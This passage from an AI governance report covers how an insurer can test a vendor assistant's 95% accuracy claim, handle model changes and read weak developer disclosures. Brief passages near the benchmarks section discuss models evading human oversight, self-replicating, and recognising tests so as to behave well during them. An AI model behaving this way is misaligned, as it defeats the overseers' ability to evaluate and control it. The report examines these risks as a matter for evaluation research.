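The mapping is more useful where it shows a gap. NIST suggests recording the version of the underlying model in a company's inventory of AI systems (GV-1.6-003), but the mapping lists no applicable control. If the insurer built its controls only from the catalogue, it might not know which model its test results applied to. According to the Secure Controls Framework's *Fine Tuning Risk Mitigation* (2026), the catalogue has since reached version 2026.2, with 1,534 controls, so users should check whether the matches have changed.

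Comparing the NIST, ISO and EU documents is also difficult because they cover different things. Dhiman points out that the AI Act applies to systems and the companies responsible for them, the AI RMF to the work of managing risk, and ISO/IEC 42001 to an organisation's management system. An organisation can therefore use one control for several requirements, and may need several controls for a single requirement.

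He proposes a single register that links every control to its sources and evidence. For the vendor's life insurance pricing tool, for example, one test on 50,000 past policyholders' records could serve all three documents, but the vendor would need to file it differently for each. For the AI Act, the vendor needs a signed report and reasons for its choice of metrics. An ISO auditor would look for proof that the vendor followed its own testing procedure. For the AI RMF, the vendor documents the outcome and vouches for it itself.

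Dhiman also keeps the three frameworks' conclusions about risk separate. In his credit-scoring example, the bank records the system as legally high-risk even if the bank's own measurements suggest the risk is low. Otherwise a manager might use a good test result to argue that a legal duty no longer applies.

Srivastava's proposal has not been tested in real companies. He has also published a crosswalk that links his method to 51 of the AI RMF's 72 subcategories. That figure includes partial matches, and he doesn't claim that using the method satisfies any of the subcategories.

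### The same words with different evidence

The Secure Controls Framework has a control that matches NIST's action on capability claims almost word for word. NIST's action begins "Evaluate claims of model capabilities", and the control begins "Mechanisms exist to evaluate claims". Both end with "empirically validated methods". The mapping gives the match a strength of 10.

The opening words greatly affect what evidence the insurer needs. It could show that a mechanism exists by producing a written testing procedure, a testing tool and a list of trained staff. To show that it has evaluated a claim, it needs a result for that claim. Suppose the insurer bought three AI products this year, tested two and skipped the assistant because the launch date was close. It has a mechanism and has used it, but nobody has checked the 95% claim. An auditor who sampled the records would discover this only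 if the sample included the assistant.

The mapping labels the relationship "intersects with" rather than "equal", which by NIST's definition means each item contains something the other lacks. It does so without specifying the differences, and a busy reader who sees the matching words and the strength of 10 may well miss the label. The mapping also links the same control to MS-2.5-001, NIST's warning against extrapolating from narrow tests, though only with a strength of 3. The insurer could therefore tick both lines on the basis of one written procedure.

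The insurer can solve this by recording evidence for each claim rather than each control. For every AI product, the register should show what the seller claimed, when the claim was tested, on which version and with what result. An empty row would then show that the assistant had not been tested.

### The 95% claim from start to finish

Suppose the vendor has improved the assistant since running its own test, and the insurer now tests version 4.2 on the 200 random messages described earlier. Half are simple questions, such as when a payment is due, and half concern exclusions and disputes. Before the test, the insurer decided that the assistant may answer a type of question only if it gets at least 90% of that type right. The assistant gets 184 of the 200 messages right, or 92%.

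| Step | Entry in the insurer's register |
|---|---|
| Framework clauses | MS-2.3-002 (evaluate claims), MEASURE 2.3 (realistic conditions), GV-1.3-002 (minimum thresholds) |
| Claim | The vendor says that 95% of answers are correct. The insurer tests this for version 4.2 and its own customers' questions. |
| Control objective | The assistant answers only the types of question on which it has met the 90% threshold. |
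| Control on the model | The vendor uses one fixed version of the developer's model and gives 60 days' notice before changing it. |
| Control on the product | A filter outside the model sends all other questions to staff. |
| Controls on processes | The contract permits testing. Nobody launches the assistant without a signed approval. Staff report wrong answers within a day. |
| Owner | The head of customer service owns the controls. The chief risk officer makes the decision. |
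| Evidence | The 200 questions and answers, two claims handlers' marks, the product and model versions, and the confidence intervals |
| Decision rule, set before the test | Approve a type of question if the whole interval is at or above 90%. Refuse if the whole interval is below 90%. Otherwise the test is inconclusive. |
| Decision on simple questions | 98 of 100 correct, with an interval of about 93% to nearly 100%: approve |
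| Decision on exclusions and disputes | 86 of 100 correct, with an interval of about 78% to 92%: inconclusive, so staff keep answering these questions |
| Next step after an inconclusive result | One more test, with 500 new questions about exclusions and disputes |
| Triggers for review | A new model, changed instructions or documents, a new group of customers, a serious wrong answer, or six months since the test |

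The inconclusive result should not count as a pass, because the assistant's accuracy on exclusions and disputes could be 92% or only 78%. If it gets 465 of the 500 new questions right, the interval is about 90% to 95%, and the insurer can approve the assistant for these topics. If it gets 425 right, the interval is about 82% to 88%, and the vendor has to improve the assistant before another test. The insurer should decide beforehand how many extra tests it will allow.

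Where a mistake could do serious harm, Srivastava would not accept letting the assistant answer all questions for just 10% of customers. That limit reduces the number of people who receive wrong answers about flood cover, but does not protect those who do. Sending flood questions to staff protects everyone, if the filter works. The insurer can test the filter with 299 varied flood questions. If all of them reach a person, it can be 95% confident that the filter misses fewer than 1% of such questions.

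The vendor's claim of 95% is still unresolved, because that figure is at the upper edge of the interval for all 200 questions. The insurer required only 90%, so it can approve part of the product without accepting the claim. But it should not repeat the 95% figure in its advertising without better evidence.

### When the supplier changes the model

Suppose the vendor announces in May that it will move to the developer's new model in July. Discarding all the existing evidence would be wasteful, but keeping all of it would be reckless because some may no longer hold. Srivastava suggests recording in advance what each piece of evidence depends on and how heavily. Smaller changes have milder effects, but after a major change, evidence that depends critically on the changed part becomes invalid, evidence that depends on it moderately needs a new test, and evidence that depends on it slightly needs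 only a review.

The accuracy results depend critically on the model, so they no longer support the approval, and the insurer has to test the simple questions again. The filter test might need only a review if the filter runs separately from the model. The count of customers who ask about exclusions doesn't depend on the model. If nobody recorded what a piece of evidence depends on, Srivastava would have the insurer repeat the test after anything more than a minor patch.

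With 60 days' notice, the insurer can finish the new tests while customers still use the old version. In case the new version fails, the contract could require the vendor to keep the old one running for another three months, though the vendor can promise this only if the developer keeps the old model available. Otherwise the insurer has to send the affected questions to staff, so it should keep enough trained people to answer them. This reduces the savings that probably justified the purchase.

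The vendor may also fail to announce a change, perhaps because the developer didn't tell it. Chaturvedi and colleagues note that the system a regulator inspects may not be the one running the following week. The Cyber Risk Institute recommends an "AI bill of materials", a list of the components and data sources behind each use of AI. If the vendor supplied one and kept it current, the insurer could see which of its products used a model that had changed.

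The insurer can also look for unannounced changes by giving the assistant the same 100 simple questions every week. If the assistant usually gets 97 or 98 right and then gets 88, something has probably changed, and the owner should ask the vendor what it was. The product should record the model version with every answer, so that the insurer can find the customers who received answers from an untested version.

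Srivastava's rules don't cover a long series of small changes. Ten patches might each be too minor to require a new test but together alter the assistant considerably. The six-month limit on the approval covers this case by making the insurer repeat the whole test.

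## Where does current practice fall short?

The insurer can only fill in its register if developers and vendors disclose how they tested their products. Nearly all large developers publish scores, but very few publish enough detail for others to repeat the tests.

### Scores that outsiders can't check

Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, scored 13 companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose about their main models. Two researchers scored every indicator separately and agreed 89% of the time. The companies could then correct mistakes and add information, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average. These results bear most directly on capability claims:

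| What the company made public | Companies, out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Results of capability tests | 12 |
| Code and prompts for repeating those tests | 2 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Code and prompts for repeating the risk tests | 1 |
| Tests of how well its safeguards work | 3 |

If the insurer's vendor cites a developer's benchmark score, the insurer probably cannot repeat the test or find out whether the questions were in the model's training data. The score may still be correct. IBM and AI21 Labs, the two companies that released code and prompts for their capability tests, may have had worse scores than companies that released nothing.

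The average transparency score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, but this is weak evidence that companies became more secretive. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* acknowledges that the criteria changed. Of the 100 indicators, 55 were new, only nine stayed the same, and some of the others became stricter. In earlier years a company could earn a point for a description as vague as "text generation", while in 2025 it had to list the abilities it had specifically trained for. Still, some disclosure did decline. For example, in 2024 AI21 Labs disclosed how much computing power and energy it used for training, but in 2025 it did not.

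Since the Foundation Model Transparency Index began, companies have disclosed more about their models' capabilities than about the risks. The first edition (Bommasani, Klyman et al., 2023) found that companies met 62% of the indicators on capabilities and 24% of those on risks. In the 2025 edition, the figures were 40% and 32%. The smaller gap may be due to a change in the index's criteria.

The index assessed models from the first half of 2025 or earlier, and developers have since released many more. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) examined a wider set of about 102,000 published results, covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks. In 96.5% of cases, the result lacked at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test, such as the temperature or the maximum length of an answer. Every result for an agent lacked the evaluation plan and the limits that the testers had set.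 Those limits can determine the outcome, as AISI's cyber tests showed.

Developers reported fewer of their evaluation settings than outsiders did, even though developers know their own settings best. Across 180 combinations of model and benchmark for which both the developer and an outsider had published results, the outsiders reported 16.6% of the basic settings on average, and the developers reported none.

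The database draws heavily on leaderboards and English-language benchmarks, and it may miss settings that developers mentioned only in long reports. Its finding that the typical benchmark had only 10.7% of the desired documentation is less reliable. Reuel and colleagues had detailed descriptions for only 211 of the 635 benchmarks, so the figure partly reflects gaps in their database.

For 98.2% of the combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation had reported a score. Where several organisations had used the same measure, their scores differed by more than 5% in 94 of 181 cases. Some of these differences may be due to chance, because Reuel and colleagues applied the same 5% threshold however many questions a benchmark had. Others may arise because organisations use the same name for different tests. For example, a score of 99.4% for GPT-5 on "MATH" is actually the score that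 the firm Artificial Analysis reported for the advanced questions in MATH-500.

Many papers also don't report how reliable their grading was. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) surveyed 55 papers on evaluating AI agents and found that 26 gave no chance-corrected measure of agreement between graders. The correction matters because two graders who each pass 90% of answers at random will agree 82% of the time. Caban chose the papers to cover particular kinds of fault, so the share in the whole field could be higher or lower. Some benchmarks score answers by a fixed rule and have no second grader to compare, though somebody still has to check that the rule is right.

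### The reasons for not disclosing more

Wan and colleagues invited 23 companies to take part, and seven prepared their own reports, down from 14 the year before. One company that declined said it didn't see itself as an AI developer. Another thought this kind of transparency was inappropriate for companies that sell mainly to other businesses. This objection is hard to accept because the three highest scorers (IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs) all sell mainly to businesses.

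A third company said its team was too busy. Answering 100 detailed questions within a few weeks takes real work, especially around a product launch. But benchmark settings fit in a few lines, and whoever ran the test already has them. Being busy may explain why a report lacks detail on the day of release, but not six months later. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models, so they already have a way to add information after release.

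Wan and colleagues suggest further reasons that companies may be less willing to state. Good capability scores help sell a model, while publishing a risk could help someone sue the company. Copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and competition discourages them from describing how they use computing power.

These reasons explain some gaps much better than others. A company facing a copyright lawsuit has an obvious motive for not listing its training data, but it could still report that it found, say, 3% of a benchmark's questions in that data. Competition is a weak reason to withhold a test's temperature setting, because competitors would learn almost nothing from it.

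IBM scored 95 out of 100, so extensive disclosure is possible. But a leading developer might lose more by disclosing as much. IBM estimates that its model cost about $10 million to build, and IBM probably had fewer secrets worth protecting than a company competing to have the most capable model. The comparison with IBM is more convincing for test settings, which are no more sensitive for a large model than for a small one.

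### What the popular benchmarks leave out

Even fully documented benchmarks may not cover the abilities that regulators care about. Prandi, Suriani and colleagues (2025), in *Bench-2-CoP*, compared benchmark questions with the abilities and tendencies listed in the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI. They chose five benchmarks from five large developers' reports and added a newer one, Humanity's Last Exam, for a total of 194,955 questions. An AI model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, sorted the questions after the researchers had compared its judgments with those of experts on a sample of 597.

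About 105,000 questions concerned a model's tendency to make things up. Only 31 concerned cyberattacks, 17 concerned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and five concerned autonomous action. None tested whether a model could evade human oversight, copy or improve itself, or carry out AI research.

The large figure is less impressive than it looks because more than 88,000 of those questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions on 57 subjects, and the study treated any wrong answer to a factual question as making something up. Confusing two dates and inventing a court case would both count, though the second is a much bigger problem for a law firm.

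The zeros are probably accurate for these six benchmarks. Gemini found 76% of the capabilities the experts had marked in the sample. If the benchmarks had contained five questions about self-replication, Gemini would have had less than a 0.1% chance of missing all five, assuming it recognises rare topics as well as common ones.

But the zeros are unsurprising. All six benchmarks consist of questions and answers, and a developer can learn more about whether a model can copy itself to another computer by having it try. Prandi and colleagues excluded coding tests, which are closer to AI research. They also excluded SecureBio's biology tests, although their table shows that OpenAI and Anthropic use them. They acknowledge that developers commission specialised and often confidential tests from organisations such as METR and Apollo. The study therefore shows that a developer can't use scores on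 these popular benchmarks as evidence that its model lacks these abilities, but it doesn't show that nobody tests for them.

Public tests already existed for two of the three missing abilities. METR published RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, in November 2024, and AISI published RepliBench, on self-replication, in April 2025. Newer tests, such as DualChem and AISI's simulated networks, also go well beyond the 17 questions on weapons and the 31 on cyberattacks. Apollo's assessment at OpenAI should provide some evidence on evading oversight, but it began only in November 2026.

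Developers can reasonably say that methods for testing loss of control are immature. This argument is strongest for tests of whether a model can evade oversight, because a model that is good at this might also recognise the test and behave well. It is weaker for self-replication and AI research, where developers can start with public tasks. In weapons tests, the need for secrecy justifies withholding the questions but, as with government tests, not the method.

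### Who tests before buying, and who keeps the results?

Figures on how many organisations test AI before using it need care, because they depend on who replies and what counts as a test. If a survey goes to 1,000 companies, 200 reply, and 140 of those say they test AI products first, the reported share will be 70%. But if only a fifth of the other 800 companies test, the true share is 30%.

The transparency index had a similar problem. Companies that prepared their own reports scored considerably higher than those whose reports the researchers compiled. Some of the difference may arise because preparing a report can lead a company to disclose more, but companies with little to show also have less reason to volunteer.

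Asking whether a company follows a framework is even less informative. In *A Possible Approach for Evaluating AI Standards Development*, a report published by NIST, Lane (2026) warns that the adoption of a standard is difficult to measure. Researchers could count purchases, downloads and citations, survey potential users, or compare companies' published documents with what the standard recommends. None of these methods tests an AI system, and an insurer could download the AI RMF, cite it in its annual report and still buy an untested assistant.

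A better survey would ask each company only about the last AI product it approved. It would request the kind of details in the insurer's register and ask whether the company still has the test answers. Companies would find it harder to answer these questions by describing what they intend to do. A national statistics office could include the questions in a compulsory business survey, so that more companies would reply.

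Keeping a model's answers matters because mistakes in a test are often discovered later. In *The Knowledge Layer Model (KLM)*, Ozturk and Aydiner (2026) describe how their own organisation compared a small AI model with a larger one. The larger model appeared to answer 8.8% of questions correctly and the smaller one 8.0%. They later found that the scoring program accepted false matches, but they couldn't rescore the answers because the originals were missing. For another test, they had to work out the number of correct answers from a rounded summary.

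Such records cost little to keep, since 200 questions and answers fit in a small file. Privacy is a better reason to delete them, because customers' messages may describe illnesses or debts. The insurer could remove names and policy numbers before the test and keep the rest for as long as it relies on the result.

### Complete files with the wrong evidence

An insurer can hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate and a complete crosswalk without having any evidence that its assistant answers questions correctly, because neither has to include a test result for the product. Ozturk and Aydiner add that documents supporting capability claims often describe how a system is supposed to behave rather than how it behaved in a test. Ozturk and Aydiner don't measure how often this happens, and they have a stake in the question because their organisation develops a system for recording evidence.

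Sometimes the evidence is real but comes from a different product. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how Boeing added a subsystem to its 737 MAX-8 airliner and argued to regulators that the subsystem's success in a military tanker, the KC-46, was sufficient evidence. But the system differed in important ways on the MAX-8, and pilots didn't know about the differences. Fatal accidents followed, and the fleet was grounded for well over a year.

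A vendor makes the same mistake on a smaller scale if it submits a test report from a car insurer to support a claim about home insurance. The buyer's form may be complete and the report accurate, but the report contains no evidence about home insurance topics such as flood cover.

Kroll and colleagues blame incentives for much of this. Managers often see safety work as a source of cost and delay, so employees may carry out the required steps without asking whether they reduce any risk. Kroll and colleagues criticise AI audits and documentation on the same grounds. Their evidence comes from histories of disasters, which leave out companies whose safety work was equally superficial but that had no accident, so it is hard to tell how common the problem is.

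Audits catch only some of these cases. Suppose a company uses 40 AI products and has no evidence for eight of them. An auditor who checks five products at random has a 31% chance of seeing none of the eight. Checking ten products reduces the chance to 8%. If the company chooses which products the auditor checks, it can leave out all eight. A buyer should therefore ask for the file on the product it is about to buy, whatever the auditor concluded about the company.

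Cost and speed are better excuses for skipping some tests than others. If two claims handlers each need three minutes to mark an answer, marking 200 answers takes 20 hours of work. An insurer that plans to offer an assistant to all its customers can afford that. It may not be able to afford a trial with tens of thousands of conversations, and a small firm can't repeat one after every update. A firm that can't run such a trial can make a more modest claim or restrict the product. A fixed launch date is a reason to leave untested topics out of the launch rather than approve them.

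### Do the frameworks reduce harm?

All of this assumes that organisations would do less harm if they followed the frameworks properly. Nobody appears to have shown this for the AI RMF or ISO/IEC 42001. Lane reports that very little research has examined whether standards of any kind achieve their goals, and that for emerging technologies such as AI the research is "even more scarce or nonexistent". One reason is that people often treat publishing a standard as the goal. The frameworks' supporters are therefore making an untested claim of their own, although the lack of research isn't evidence that the frameworks fail.

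Lane proposes starting with a theory of change, which sets out how a standard is supposed to produce a result. For the insurer, a framework might lead staff to test sellers' claims. Managers might then reject or restrict weak products because of the tests, so that customers get fewer wrong answers and lose less money. Researchers can measure each step. If companies run the tests but approve the products anyway, better test methods won't help much.

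Researchers also need to estimate what would have happened without the framework. Comparing companies that follow a framework with those that don't could mislead, because careful companies may be more likely to adopt one. Comparing the same companies before and after adoption could mislead too, because AI models improve in the meantime. Lane suggests comparing how much adopters and non-adopters improve. If wrong answers fall from 10% to 5% at companies that adopt a framework and from 12% to 8% at the others, the estimated effect is one percentage point, not five. This works only if the two groups would otherwise have improved by the same amount.

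US insurance might suit such a study well. State regulators have adopted the model bulletin on insurers' use of AI at different times, and some haven't adopted it. Researchers could put the same realistic questions to insurers' assistants before and after a state adopts the bulletin, and do the same in other states. They should focus on insurers that operate in one state, since a national company probably uses the same procedures everywhere. They shouldn't rely only on complaint counts, because an insurer with better procedures may also record more complaints.

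A randomised study would be stronger. An industry body could offer a random half of a group of companies free help with a framework, and outsiders could later test both halves' assistants. If companies' error rates have a standard deviation of five percentage points, the study would need about 100 companies in each half to have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point reduction. If only half of the companies accepted the help, the average effect would shrink to one point, and the study would need about 400 in each half.

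Lane's approach is well established in fields such as development economics, so immature methods are a weak excuse for not doing this research. Cost is a better excuse, at least for randomised studies, though studies that use existing data can be much cheaper. Lane cites a proposal from another context to spend $5 million a year on evaluating a US programme of AI research resources, which is a little over 1% of the programme's $2.6 billion budget over six years.

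Some difficulties would remain even with more funding. Companies often follow several standards at once, which makes it hard to separate their effects, and a result from insurance might not apply to hospitals. Catastrophic harms are also too rare for any study to measure how often they occur. Researchers could instead use auditing games to test whether safety teams that follow a framework find a dangerous ability hidden in a model more often than teams that don't.
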